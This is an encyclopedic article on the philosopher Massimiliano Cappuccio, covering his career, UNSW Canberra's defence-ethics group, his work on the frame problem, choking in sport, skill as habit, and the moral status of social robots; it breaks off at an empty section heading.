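# Massimiliano Cappuccio: from the phenomenology of embodiment to defence ethics at UNSW Canberra

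## Education, academic posts and the defence ethics group at UNSW Canberra

Massimiliano (Max) L. Cappuccio is an Italian-trained philosopher of cognitive science who works on human skill, social robots and the ethics of military technology. He is deputy director of the Values in Defence and Security Technology (VDST) group at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. His first publications, in the early 2000s, were about Alan Turing. Since then he has written about mirror neurons, pointing gestures, athletes who fail under pressure, robots for autistic children, and soldiers who work alongside autonomous machines.

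His starting point was phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, in the tradition of Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A phenomenologist asks what a hammer is like for a practised carpenter before asking what happens in the carpenter's brain. Much of Cappuccio's work also belongs to embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its interaction with the world, and not on the brain's internal symbols alone. Enactivism, a strand of embodied cognition, holds that mind arises from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Some enactivists find a first trace of mind in a bacterium swimming towards sugar. All of these approaches emphasise pre-reflective action, what people do or feel without deliberate thought, as in habit and practised skill.

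The later work also uses the terms "virtue ethics" and "anthropomorphism". Virtue ethics is the practice of judging conduct by the character it expresses and forms, rather than by rules or outcomes. Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see intentions, goals and feelings in things that may have none, such as a robot that turns its head when someone speaks.

Cappuccio came to work on military technology partly through his interest in skill and partly, it seems, through opportunity. He studied how practised action breaks down in sport, a problem that also concerns armed forces. His UNSW staff biography, *Dr Max Cappuccio*, lists a workshop called TEMPER, on training, enhancement and military performance, among the events he organises. The opportunity came through robotics. While teaching in the Gulf, he began to run conferences on social robots, where speakers discussed trust, attachment and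 responsibility, and the same questions apply to machines that serve with soldiers. He then moved to Canberra at about the time that the Australian government put money into the ethics of autonomous systems.

### Training and fellowships, to 2012

Cappuccio took his first degree at the University of Milan, with an Erasmus exchange year at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation in Amsterdam. His master's thesis, on Turing and the origins of computationalism (the view that thinking is a form of computation), won a national prize from the Istituto Italiano per gli Studi Filosofici in 2006. UNSW says the thesis was published as a book after it won the prize, but dates the book, *Alan Turing: l'uomo, la macchina, l'enigma*, to 2005 in the publication list on the same page. Either one date is slightly wrong or the thesis was already in print when it won.

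He did his doctorate at Pavia and spent two years of it in Paris, at the École Normale Supérieure and at CREA, a research centre of the École Polytechnique. There he studied neurophenomenology, which pairs careful first-person description of an experience with scientific study of the brain. He defended his dissertation in 2008. It was about mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same, and phenomenological accounts of empathy.

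Cappuccio then held short appointments for four years. In 2009 he spent seven months at Stirling and Edinburgh on a fellowship from the Royal Society of Edinburgh and the Caledonian Foundation, and between 2010 and 2012 he published three papers with the Stirling philosopher Michael Wheeler. After the fellowship, he spent a postdoctoral year at Bentley University in Massachusetts, with a visiting position at Harvard's Philosophical Psychology Lab. In 2011 and 2012 he spent periods at the University of Hertfordshire and, on a Danish government fellowship, at the University of Copenhagen's Center for Subjectivity Research.

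The last of these stays changed the direction of his research. In 2012 he went to the University of Memphis as a Fulbright scholar, for nine months according to UNSW, or from June to December according to the Fulbright Scholar Program's *Massimiliano Cappuccio*. The Fulbright entry lists Milan, where he was a research affiliate, as his home institution and Shaun Gallagher, a leading philosopher of embodied cognition, as his host. The project was about pointing and pantomime in the evolution of gesture, but in *Introduction* (2015), which opens a journal issue on sport, Cappuccio thanks Memphis for hosting the first stage of a different project, which joined embodied cognition to sport psychology. He also names six scholars he had learned from in those years: the phenomenologists Gallagher and Dan Zahavi; the enactivist Dan Hutto; Tom Carr, an experimental psychologist who studies performance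 under pressure; and David Papineau and John Sutton, philosophers of mind with an interest in sport and skill.

### United Arab Emirates University

Cappuccio then spent about five years in the philosophy department of United Arab Emirates University (UAEU) in Al Ain, a job that UNSW's biography omits. He was there by the time of a 2013–14 grant from the university and the country's National Research Foundation, on which he was principal investigator. In November 2015 he was an assistant professor and coordinated the university's interdisciplinary programme in cognitive science, according to UAEU's *1st Joint UAE Symposium on Social Robotics* (2015), the programme of a conference he helped to organise. A year later he was associate professor and director of the Interdisciplinary Cognitive Science Lab, according to UAEU's news item *Professors planning to develop the first emotional robot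 in UAE*. The item is now dated 2022, but it announces the second symposium in the series, so it must come from 2016. NYU Abu Dhabi's *4th Joint UAE Symposium on Social Robotics* still lists him as assistant professor in February 2019, which looks like an old title carried forward.

The 2013–14 grant paid for research on sport. In July 2013 Cappuccio's project held a symposium in Granada on fast motor actions and choking, the breakdown of a practised skill under pressure. A four-day international conference followed in February 2014, co-sponsored by the Abu Dhabi Sports Council. The first two days, in Al Ain, covered research and theory, and the last two, in Abu Dhabi city, covered training and coaching. Carr and Hutto gave keynotes, as did Jesús Ilundáin-Agurruza, a philosopher of sport who became one of Cappuccio's most frequent co-authors.

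The organisers argued in PhilEvents' *First International Conference in Embodied Cognition and Sport Psychology* that coaches could draw better training methods from embodied cognitive science, and that cognitive scientists could test a model by seeing whether it improved athletes' performance. The second claim is less secure than the first, because a theory of skill can be true without being useful to a coach, and a training method can work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. A special issue of the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* came out of the conference in 2015. In July and August of both 2015 and 2017, Cappuccio was a visiting professor at two Australian universities, Macquarie and Wollongong, where he worked on skill and expertise. MIT Press published his *Handbook of Embodied Cognition and Sport Psychology* in 2019.

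The robotics symposia, which UAEU ran jointly with New York University Abu Dhabi, began in November 2015. Cappuccio and Friederike Eyssel, a social psychologist who studies how people respond to robots, were the only members of the scientific committee. The organisers held that engineers needed psychologists to help design social robots, because psychologists have models of how people interpret one another and methods for measuring how people react to machines. Giorgio Metta spoke on iCub, a child-sized humanoid, and Takanori Shibata on PARO, a therapeutic robot in the form of a seal. In his own talk, Cappuccio traced the difficulty of programming ethical decisions to one of his earlier subjects, the frame problem, which concerns how an intelligent system can tell what is relevant in a situation without checking everything it knows.

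Around the time of the second symposium, in 2016, Cappuccio and the roboticist Jose Berengueres announced a plan for a robot that would express and interpret emotion through touch, gaze and gesture, without language. Cappuccio told UAEU to imagine "something like a pet". His lab was to test how people responded to the robot, while Berengueres's was to build the prototype and revise it based on the results. The design follows from embodied cognition because it bases the social bond on bodily exchange rather than conversation.

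By the third symposium, held over four days in February 2018, ethics took up much of the programme. UAEU's *JSSR2018* (2018) lists a round table on "pseudo-persons" and virtue ethics, and a keynote by Ronald Arkin, the American roboticist best known for proposing that software could keep armed robots within the laws of war. Jakub Złotowski, a researcher in human-robot interaction, objected there that his colleagues use "anthropomorphism" both for a robot's humanlike looks and for what users perceive in it. He wanted researchers to separate the two so that they could compare studies. The distinction also matters for military robots, because many look nothing like a person but their operators may still grow attached to them.

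Several people from these meetings continued to work with Cappuccio when he turned to military subjects. Eyssel and Alessandro Lanteri, a business scholar who spoke in 2018, later wrote a paper with him on resistance to autonomous systems. Fady Alnajjar, a UAEU computer scientist who helped to organise the symposia, co-wrote another on autonomous weapons. Jai Galliott, the director of the Canberra group, was a co-author of both papers.

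### The move to Canberra

In 2018 Cappuccio visited the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology and the Creative Robotics Lab at UNSW Sydney, whose founder, Mari Velonaki, had spoken at that year's symposium. An undated author note, 49th Shelf's *About Massimiliano L. Cappuccio*, lists him as both associate professor at UAEU and research associate at UNSW. In February 2019 he was still convening the fourth symposium under UAEU's name. By 2020 he was publishing with Galliott and the lawyer Tim McFarland on big data and military systems. He therefore moved from the Gulf to UNSW in about 2019, with some overlap between the two jobs.

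His present rank is uncertain. The staff biography, as it stood in November 2026, lists him as a research fellow in the School of Engineering and Technology. In September 2026, UNSW's *Shaping technology around the human experience*, a page about ethics in defence engineering, listed him as a senior lecturer, which is a different grade in Australian universities. Research fellow has better support, because Security & Defence PLuS, an alliance to which UNSW belongs, also gives him that title in *Conference on Autonomous Weapons Includes Speakers from PLuS Alliance Partners* (2023). But the narrative part of the staff biography stops in 2018, so the biography may not have been updated to show a later promotion.

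### The VDST group

The group's founding date is uncertain, but it existed by 2018–19, when Galliott held a fellowship at West Point and the Modern War Institute's *Jai Galliott* described him as its leader. Galliott is a former Royal Australian Navy officer who has written or edited books on military robots, spying and soldier enhancement. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Jai Galliott*, he also held an appointment at a technology centre in Oxford.

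The group uses value-sensitive design, a method based on the idea that every design choice favours some values over others, usually without anyone saying so, and that designers do better to make those values explicit and choose among them while the system is still being designed. UNSW's ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers offer to do this for robots, artificial intelligence, cyber systems and human enhancement.

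In Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, Galliott gave the example of a tank with a computer vision system that identifies an armed person and aims a gun at them. The designers have to decide whether the screen shows a confidence percentage or a plain green box. A green box encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output uncritically, which in this setting can get someone killed. A programmer who chooses the box has made an ethical decision, perhaps without noticing. Galliott planned to survey defence personnel about what they expected of robotic colleagues, have ethicists and lawyers work alongside the engineers, and look for protective uses of the same technology, such as software that recognises ambulances and hospitals and warns the soldier.

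This is a sensible way to catch such decisions early. The group's account of whose values go into the machine is less satisfying. In *Value-Sensitive Design*, a UNSW sheet for prospective partners, the group offers to insert "specific organisational values" into military and security products. Those are presumably the client's values, and the sheet has no step for deciding whether they are good. It lists "limiting negative PR" as a benefit, next to the prevention of misuse. UNSW also describes the method as proven to give better design outcomes, but cites no trial or comparison in the sheet.

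The group's publicity describes two projects. The first is a A$1 million study, which one sheet describes as covering the ethical and legal implications of the US Department of Defense's development of drones. UNSW's *Value-Sensitive Design of Trusted Systems*, a second sheet, describes a A$1 million study of trusted autonomous systems in general, which is probably the same project. The other project is a long-term programme to build ethics and law into future autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. UNSW lists the Australian and US defence departments as partners, along with the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a A$50 million body that the Australian government launched in 2017.

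The long-term programme is almost certainly the one that the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra announced in March 2019. Galliott led it with the Queensland legal scholar Rain Liivoja. It had A$9 million over five years, and the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) described it as the world's largest investment in the social dimension of military robotics. The research centre supported it from the government's Next Generation Technologies Fund, and the two universities contributed a combined A$3.5 million, according to Computerworld. It ran from January 2019 to June 2024. The University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* names only Galliott and Liivoja as members, so any part Cappuccio had in it was not a leading one.

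The announcement drew criticism, some of it personal. Galliott had once signed an open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons and supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty against them. He changed his mind in 2015 and now argued that a ban would never come, and that ethicists would do more good by working with the people who build the weapons. Mary Wareham, of the campaign and Human Rights Watch, called the research "doomed" because it was based on the assumption that engineers can program ethics and the laws of war into a machine. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW, was "severely disappointed" in his university. He warned that such weapons would reach the black market and carry out any order, however evil.

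Wareham's objection counts more against the slogan of embedding ethics in weapons than against the work Galliott described. A better screen, or a warning that a building is a hospital, leaves the moral judgement to a person, so the machine does not need to understand the laws of war. Walsh's objection is harder to answer through better design, because anyone who buys or steals a weapon can remove the safeguards its designers put in. Galliott's reply that a ban is unattainable is a political forecast. If a ban is in fact attainable, research that makes such weapons more acceptable could help to prevent it.

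It is doubtful whether the group is still active. UNSW still listed Cappuccio as deputy director in November 2026, as Security & Defence PLuS had in December 2023 when reporting on a Canberra conference he organised under his own Defence grant. But the large programme ended in mid-2024. The 2026 page on ethics in defence engineering repeats the group's old claims about its expertise and lists two researchers, Cappuccio and Keith Joiner, who specialises in testing aircraft systems. It does not list Galliott or name a director. The Army Research Centre describes Galliott as director, but the description is undated and mentions no book later than 2021, so it does not show who leads the group now. Work on the ethics of autonomous weapons continues on the campus under Deane-Peter Baker of the School of Humanities and Social Sciences. Security & Defence PLuS (2025) reported that he leads a project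 to measure how ready such systems are to operate ethically, under a multi-year contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

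## Phenomenology, the frame problem and skilled action

Cappuccio's 2005 book on Turing has a subtitle that translates as "towards a genealogy of the incomputable". In 1936, before anyone had built a computer, Turing showed that computers would have limits, because no general procedure can answer certain precisely stated mathematical questions. In a later chapter, which UNSW lists as *The Seminal Speculation of a Precursor*, Cappuccio presents him as a forerunner of embodied cognition. This is surprising, since Turing was behind the computer model of the mind, but there is some evidence for it. In 1950 he suggested giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English as one would teach a child. But he also suggested chess as an alternative, and did not choose between the two.

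Cappuccio's work on mirror neurons dates from his doctorate. In a 2008 article he related them to the fifth of Husserl's *Cartesian Meditations*, which is about how one person experiences another. Husserl thought that we see another person's body from the start as a living body like our own, rather than inferring from its movements that it has a mind. Mirror neurons seem to provide a mechanism for this, because they link seeing an action to performing it. But they do not prove the idea, since the link could be a by-product of understanding what the other animal is doing. People also understand many actions they cannot perform, such as a bird taking off.

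By 2010 Cappuccio was connecting mirror neurons with "skilful coping", Hubert Dreyfus's term. Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who used Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) rested on a false picture of the mind. Most of Cappuccio's writing about skill discusses Dreyfus's views on the frame problem and on expertise, which Cappuccio at first sought to correct and later defended.

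### The frame problem and the background

The frame problem began as a technical puzzle in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that, for a machine to reason about its actions, they had to write down everything each action left unchanged as well as what it changed. Philosophers then used the name for the broader problem of relevance. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, posed it for all "non-magical systems", people as well as machines.

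Daniel Dennett's example from 1984 shows why the frame problem is hard. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this but fails to work out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it is still outside the room ignoring thousands of them when the bomb goes off.

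More rules would not have saved the third robot, because it would need another rule to decide whether each rule about relevance was relevant, and so on without end.

In *When the Twain Meet*, Cappuccio and Wheeler (2010) used the frame problem to test whether analytic philosophers of mind and phenomenologists could work together. They separated two levels of explanation, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Postanalytic and Metacontinental*. Phenomenology describes what a person experiences and does, while cognitive science describes the mechanisms inside the person. Neither reduces to the other, but each can correct the other. For example, Dreyfus used Heidegger to explain why AI programs kept failing.

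Cappuccio and Wheeler's *Ground-Level Intelligence* (2012) starts from Dreyfus's account of why people seldom end up like Dennett's robots. On this account, every action depends on an open-ended background of bodily skill, attitudes and social custom that the agent takes for granted. A mountain looks climbable to a practised climber without her comparing its measurements with a list of her abilities. Relevance is already part of how she sees the situation, so she needs no rule to find it and the regress never starts.

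They then divide the problem into relevance within a context and movement between contexts. A speaker at a microphone deals with the first when breathing, pacing the words and waiting for the signal to begin. If a fire alarm sounds, the speaker has to switch to looking for an exit, which is the second. No list could cover every such interruption. Dreyfus thought that the same skilled responsiveness handled both, without any inner representation of the world. The 2012 chapter gives representations a role in switching between contexts that Wheeler had not given them in 2008 either.

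Its main example is King George VI, who repeated tongue twisters before he announced on the radio that the country was at war. He stuttered, and he had not expected to be king. Nothing in his situation drew him towards the microphone, so Cappuccio and Wheeler conclude that he could not have got there just by responding to his surroundings. The routine let him step back from the situation and create one in which he could speak. They suggest that batsmen do something similar with their little rituals before each ball.

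They call such a routine an action-oriented representation. It describes a place only in relation to what one agent is doing, whereas an ordinary map describes it the same way for every user and purpose. Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built around 1990, recorded a wall as a stretch in which its sonar kept detecting something close on the right while its compass bearing stayed the same. This record was good enough for getting around the office, but no use for measuring it. Toto also had no large store of facts, so it never had to search one for the relevant facts.

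The king's routine avoids the regress in a related way, by pointing to a part of the background without describing the whole. Cappuccio and Wheeler compare the routine to an encyclopedia that contains its own index, whereas a full description would be like an encyclopedia that contained itself.

The tongue twisters are weak evidence for this. They may just have loosened the king's jaw, and Cappuccio and Wheeler allow that such routines may work partly by physical means. If the effect was entirely physical, the routine represented nothing. The king also had to sense that this was a moment for tongue twisters and not for a glass of whisky. Cappuccio and Wheeler attribute that to the background as well, so they still rely mainly on the background to stop the regress.

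Erik Rietveld, a Dutch philosopher, objected to dividing the problem. He cited patients with utilisation behaviour, a disorder in which someone may see a bed in another person's house and start making it. Rietveld thinks this happens when a skill becomes disconnected from the background, and that healthy skill therefore cannot be confined to one context. Cappuccio and Wheeler draw the opposite conclusion from the same patients. They argue that someone who makes a stranger's bed still knows how to make beds, but no longer notices the boundary between that task and the visit as a whole, and doesn't respond to the host's surprised face. Healthy people do notice the boundary, which suggests that it is real. This seems the better reading, though it shows only that people distinguish contexts, not that they use representations to do so.

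People sometimes come close to the frame problem. In what Heidegger calls Angst, the king might notice a red light on the microphone and begin to wonder why he is there and what his actions mean, with every answer raising another question. He recovers when he becomes absorbed in ordinary business again, but a machine, on this account, has no such business to return to. In 2014 Cappuccio and the enactivist Tom Froese edited a volume on such breakdowns of meaning, *Enactive Cognition at the Edge of Sense-Making*.

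Cappuccio and Wheeler took the regress from Dreyfus. It resembles Wittgenstein's point that a rule cannot determine how it should be applied, but they do not mention or cite him in the 2012 chapter. When Cappuccio later compared the regress with an argument from analytic philosophy, he chose one of Gilbert Ryle's.

### Choking under pressure

An athlete who chokes is in something like the king's position, because questions that practice had made unnecessary come back and get in the way. Many psychologists think athletes choke because they pay attention to their own movements. Practice turns a sequence of separately controlled steps into one fluent action, and monitoring the steps breaks it up again.

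Sian Beilock, Carr and colleagues tested this in 2002 by having footballers dribble a ball through a line of cones. Experienced players slowed down when they had to report which side of the foot had last touched the ball, but not when they had to listen for a particular word. Novices did better when they attended to the foot. So did the experienced players when they used their weaker foot, so the effect seems to depend on how practised the movement is rather than on who is making it. In 2004 Rob Gray found that pressure made expert baseball batters worse at hitting but better at judging which way their bat was moving, as one would expect if pressure turns attention inwards.

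The rival explanation is that worry distracts the player by taking up working memory needed for the task. This fits mental arithmetic better than a golf putt, but an anxious athlete could easily suffer from both problems. Cappuccio wrote a long chapter on self-consciousness and choking with Gray, Carr and two other psychologists, Denise Hill and Christopher Mesagno, for the 2019 *Handbook of Embodied Cognition and Sport Psychology*.

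In 2020 Cappuccio, Michael Kirchhoff, Alnajjar and Jun Tani proposed a mechanism based on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to make the predictions come true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. The arm is still hanging down at that moment, so the brain has to give less weight to the arm's sensory signals until the movement catches up. A player who anxiously attends to the arm gives those signals more weight, and the prediction fails to bring about the movement, hence the paper's title, *Unfulfilled Prophecies in Sport Performance*. The four also added loss of confidence to the model and argued that the model could account for both self-focus and distraction.

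The idea is attractive because it links what the athlete feels to what the nervous system may be doing. But it is hard to test, because nobody can directly observe the weight a brain gives to a signal, and after a missed shot a researcher can always infer that the weight was wrong. An independent measure would help. UNSW lists a 2016 conference abstract in which Cappuccio set out the theory behind a portable EEG study of choking. Portable EEG records electrical activity in the brain while a person moves about.

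If instructions can later disrupt an expert's performance, coaches might do better to give fewer of them. *Choking rectified* (Hutto and Sánchez-García, 2015), published in the journal issue on choking that Cappuccio edited, makes a similar proposal. It explains skill as something that develops through dealing with an environment, with explicit instruction serving only as a scaffold for learners.

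### Does knowledge limit skill?

Cappuccio went further in 2023, in a *Synthese* article that UNSW lists as *Dreyfus is right*. Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* begins its survey of the debate with Ryle's regress argument. If every intelligent act required first considering a proposition, then considering that proposition, which can also be done well or badly, would require considering another, and so on. Cappuccio treats this regress as a close relative of the frame problem. In both cases, a finite set of statements cannot specify how it should be applied.

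From this Cappuccio concludes that skill consists of trained habit alone, and that the more a person controls an action by reflection, the less skilful it is. He calls this view Radical Habitualism. Most philosophers who take habit seriously think instead that skill combines habit with explicit knowledge. At a conference, Dreyfus once defended the same view as Cappuccio. When others pointed out that professional skiers study the snow and correct their posture during a run, he replied that they are not skiing as experts while they do so.

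Cappuccio supports this partly by pointing to how people learn. Beginners follow rules, which they discard as they become experts. He also argues that skill shouldn't be judged by factual accuracy, the standard for statements, because a skilled movement succeeds by bringing the body back into balance with its situation. Finally, he thinks that an expert's know-how is personal in a way that instructions can never be. Anyone can copy an instruction, but know-how comes from one person's history of practice, and that person can use it at once without having to interpret or check it.

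Together with Katsunori Miyahara and Ilundáin-Agurruza, Cappuccio argued that even repetitive drill can produce flexible and intelligent action. Later, in 2023, he insisted that an expert acting from habit can be fully conscious and have reasons. By "pre-reflective" he means only that the action is not controlled by explicit rules and descriptions. He uses this conception of habit again in his work on robots and moral character.

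Many philosophers disagree. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Barbara Montero argues that experts in many fields deliberately try to improve during a performance. Wayne Christensen, Sutton and Doris McIlwain argue that as movements become automatic, experts can give more attention to strategy, so thought moves to a higher level rather than disappearing.

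Cappuccio accepts that experts think while they perform and that thinking sometimes helps them to win, but he denies that it makes them more skilful. A golfer who learns to meditate may putt better as a result, but in his view she has become skilled at meditation, not at putting. He also gives the example of a meat thermometer, which saves a novice from ruining the steak without making the novice a better cook. A master uses it as one more cue, like the colour of the meat, and could manage without it. Strategy can also be habitual, as when a player of fast chess sees a good move without calculating.

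The reply protects the theory, but if every reflective part of a performance counts as unskilled, no example of an expert thinking to good effect can count against the theory. Cappuccio more or less accepts this. Even if explicit knowledge did cause better results, he writes, that "would say nothing about skilful expertise". Much of the disagreement is then about what to call skill. A coach deciding what to say at half-time still needs to know what works. Cappuccio is more cautious on that question, since he thinks instructions help in some tasks and do harm in others.

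Cappuccio also argues that the content of a representation cannot cause anything, because only physical processes move muscles. This would mean that instructions cannot help beginners either, although he agrees that they do. He can answer that instructions work on beginners through habits they already have, but then they could work on experts in the same way.

Cappuccio also changes his position in the article. He and Wheeler had treated the batsman's ritual as a representation that is part of skill itself. In 2023 he lists their joint papers among the work that diverged from Dreyfus. He now regards action-oriented representations as temporary props, which an expert uses skilfully only to the extent that habit supports them.

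In 2025 he returned to pre-reflective control in an article on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback. Cybernetics is closely connected to his 2023 account of skill, in which an expert senses a departure from balance and moves to reduce it without consulting a description of the goal. A thermostat also corrects departures from a set point, so feedback alone cannot distinguish a skill from a simple mechanism. On the 2023 account, the difference is that the expert has learned through long practice which departures matter.

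### Mind uploading

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a whole mind from a brain to a computer. If it were possible, it would seem to refute embodied cognition. In 2017 Cappuccio agreed that the two ideas are incompatible, but argued that the main problem is identity. Uploading assumes that a person can move from one physical vessel to another and remain the same individual, and therefore that a formal pattern makes her that individual. He thinks philosophers usually give the wrong reason for the incompatibility when they object that the mind is not a computation or that a computer could not be conscious.

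But a pattern can run on two computers at once, and nothing in the pattern determines which one is the original person. Embodied cognition avoids this puzzle if it ties each mind to the details of a particular body. Its defenders must then explain how much of that body can change, since people replace most of their cells and some lose limbs. Cappuccio asked whether the theory can rule out uploading.

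His later work on skill suggests one reply. If know-how depends on the body that acquired it, an upload might keep a pianist's knowledge of music but lose her ability to play. A defender of uploading would propose simulating her hands and a piano as well. But that gives the upload a kind of body, which concedes the embodied theorist's point about skill, though not the one about identity.

### Machines and context

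Cappuccio brought the frame problem into machine ethics in a 2016 conference paper on autonomous agents and ethical decisions, after raising the subject at the first robotics symposium. A delivery robot with a rule against harming bystanders might stop on the pavement to let a child pass and force a man in a wheelchair into the road, because the rule does not mention blocking pavements. The designers can add that case, but almost any fact may matter morally in some situation, and each exception can have its own exceptions.

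In 2012 he and Wheeler had concluded that machines lack the background that lets people escape this regress. In the 2023 article he wrote that a system built only on finite representations would offer a "rigid, stereotyped, incomplete guide to action". AI systems in 2026 mostly do not fit this description. They can follow a conversation from a recipe to a tax question and back. As agents, they carry out long software projects that require finding the few relevant files among thousands of unlabelled ones. They still misjudge relevance, sometimes badly, but the frame problem has been a much smaller obstacle to useful general systems than Dreyfus expected.

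Dreyfus's defenders have a partial answer, since his main target was programs built from hand-written facts and rules. A neural network learns by adjusting its responses over an enormous number of examples, which is closer to his own account of habit than to those programs. He may well have been right about why they failed, but the claim that only a creature with a body and a life of its own can tell what is relevant has fared badly. It may still be true that nothing matters to a machine in the way that the speech mattered to the king, but we can no longer predict from this which tasks the machine will fail at.

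Driving is a harder test than conversation, because a car has a fraction of a second to pick out what matters and a mistake can kill someone. Cappuccio is second of the fourteen authors listed on *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review published in the *Journal of Field Robotics* in 2026. They attribute the main shortcomings to how the cars understand a scene and make decisions, and ask whether the industry's many problems have a common root. The frame problem is an obvious candidate. They say they concentrate on failures to help research, not out of pessimism about self-driving cars.

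Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities, so the title needs some qualification. The review is mainly about personal vehicles that anybody could use, which are harder to build. A taxi company chooses its streets, maps them in advance and keeps staff on call for cars that get stuck. In Cappuccio and Wheeler's terms, the company has fixed much of the context beforehand, and people handle some of the remaining context switches. The owner of a private car would expect it to cope, with nobody on call, when a lane floods or a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

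## Moral consideration for social robots

Cappuccio's main argument about robots grew out of a panel discussion at the University of Wollongong in August 2017, according to *Robotics Aids for Character Building* (Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues, 2021). The panel discussed an article in which the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked what is wrong with abusing a lifelike robot that feels nothing. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald gave their own answer in *Sympathy for Dolores* (2019). Anco Peeters was then at Wollongong, and William McDonald was a colleague of Cappuccio's at UAEU. Dolores is a robot in the television series *Westworld*, in which people pay to do as they like to machines that look human.

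The three philosophers conclude that social robots are moral patients, meaning that how people treat them is open to moral judgement, whether or not they have rights.

### What abuse does to the abuser

Cappuccio and his two colleagues begin by denying that robots have rights. Some philosophers would grant rights to any robot with the necessary qualities, such as sentience or free will, but the three saw no reason to think that any robot had them. Others hold that societies create rights and could extend them to machines that live and work among people. Cappuccio and his colleagues agree that relationships with robots matter morally, but not that these relationships give robots rights. They borrow Sparrow's test of whether anyone would put the preservation of a robot before the rights of a human being.

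Cappuccio and colleagues then argue that what people do repeatedly, including to robots, shapes their character. Someone who enjoys beating a robot that cowers is both showing cruelty and practising it. Knowing that the robot is a machine does not prevent this, because the habits involved are pre-reflective, like an athlete's. They conclude that the abuse is wrong because of what it does to the abuser, regardless of how much it damages the robot, and they call giving in to such inclinations a form of self-harm.

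But people also swear at printers, and few philosophers think this matters morally. The three explain why robots are different using social recognition theory, which holds that people become persons and take on social roles by acknowledging one another. A teacher, for example, has authority partly because her pupils treat her as a teacher. A social robot imitates this recognition by turning towards its owner, responding to his mood and doing as he asks, so he feels that it recognises him as its master.

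People in authority over others are usually expected to have some competence, and others can complain about them, but anyone who can afford a robot gains authority over it without either constraint. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that the owner will come to enjoy unquestioned power, expect the same service from other people and, in the worst case, abuse them too. Since a robot can draw its owner into a relationship with these effects, they conclude that it merits moral consideration.

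### Objections and replies

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, raised three objections to arguments of this kind in 2010. One, the application problem, is that virtue ethics does not tell us which objects deserve consideration or how to show it. Another, the justification problem, is that even with a list of such objects, we would need a reason for including robots and leaving out clever cars. Cappuccio and colleagues answer both by pointing to recognition. Unlike a robot dog, a car does not greet its driver, even though it may be far more sophisticated.

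This gives them an imprecise criterion. They also say that people can anthropomorphise almost anything, and some cars now talk. The consideration a machine merits must therefore be a matter of degree.

Coeckelbergh also objects that such arguments are indirect. They value the robot only for the sake of human character, and so assume that humans are superior. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that they are judging the relationship between human and robot rather than ranking the two, and that virtue can mean living in balance with everything around us. This does not fully answer the objection, because on their account the relationship matters for what it does to the human being. They could have accepted the point, since if robots feel nothing, the only wrong to explain is an indirect one.

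Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, draws a more direct reason from the phenomenological tradition in which Cappuccio trained. When we see a robot flinch, we may experience it as having feelings, and Quick thinks it is a mistake to disregard that experience even if we know how the robot works. But we are sometimes right to disregard how things look, as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

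Another worry is that recognition has to be mutual, while the robot only simulates it. Cappuccio and colleagues accept that the relationship is one-sided, but answer that the owner really does enjoy being the master and that his enjoyment is enough to form the habit.

Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, raises a harder problem. A wise person can tell a robot from a human being, so she should be able to treat the robot as a thing without becoming callous. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that wisdom depends on trained feeling, not on a separate power of reasoning that overrules the emotions, and that people cannot switch off their sympathy for lifelike things at will. They add that anyone who trained herself to do so might lose some of her sympathy for people. They offer little evidence for this last claim, and there are counterexamples, such as the many surgeons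 who learn to cut into patients without wincing and remain kind.

### The worker and the child

Cappuccio and his colleagues do not think every rough act against a robot is abuse. They imagine a worker who dismantles obsolete social robots, or kicks new walking prototypes to test their balance. He gets used to seeing them as machines, although they look alive. Cappuccio and his colleagues do not blame him, because he has never had a social relationship with the robots and his job requires him not to form one.

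They then imagine a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog. Because she loves the dog, the parents should part her from it gently, perhaps with a funeral. She may learn something about loss, as she would from the death of a living pet. The worker could dismantle the same model of dog the next day without doing anything wrong.

The child's case is persuasive, but the worker's is harder for the theory to explain. If habits form regardless of what a person believes, someone who kicks lifelike machines all day should be forming one. Cappuccio and colleagues could say that the habit stays at the factory because the worker associates it with his job. But an owner who treats the robot as a game might also confine the habit to the living room, and then the objection about practical wisdom would apply again.

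Their judgement of the harshest example also depends on context. A man who collects sex robots to torture them is almost certainly vicious, they write, but we should judge a patient differently if he does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome violent urges. They therefore prefer to offer guidance to designers, employers and film-makers rather than list forbidden acts or censor what adults do with robots in private. Peeters later took up the design question with Pim Haselager in *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots*.

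### Humanising a robot and owning it

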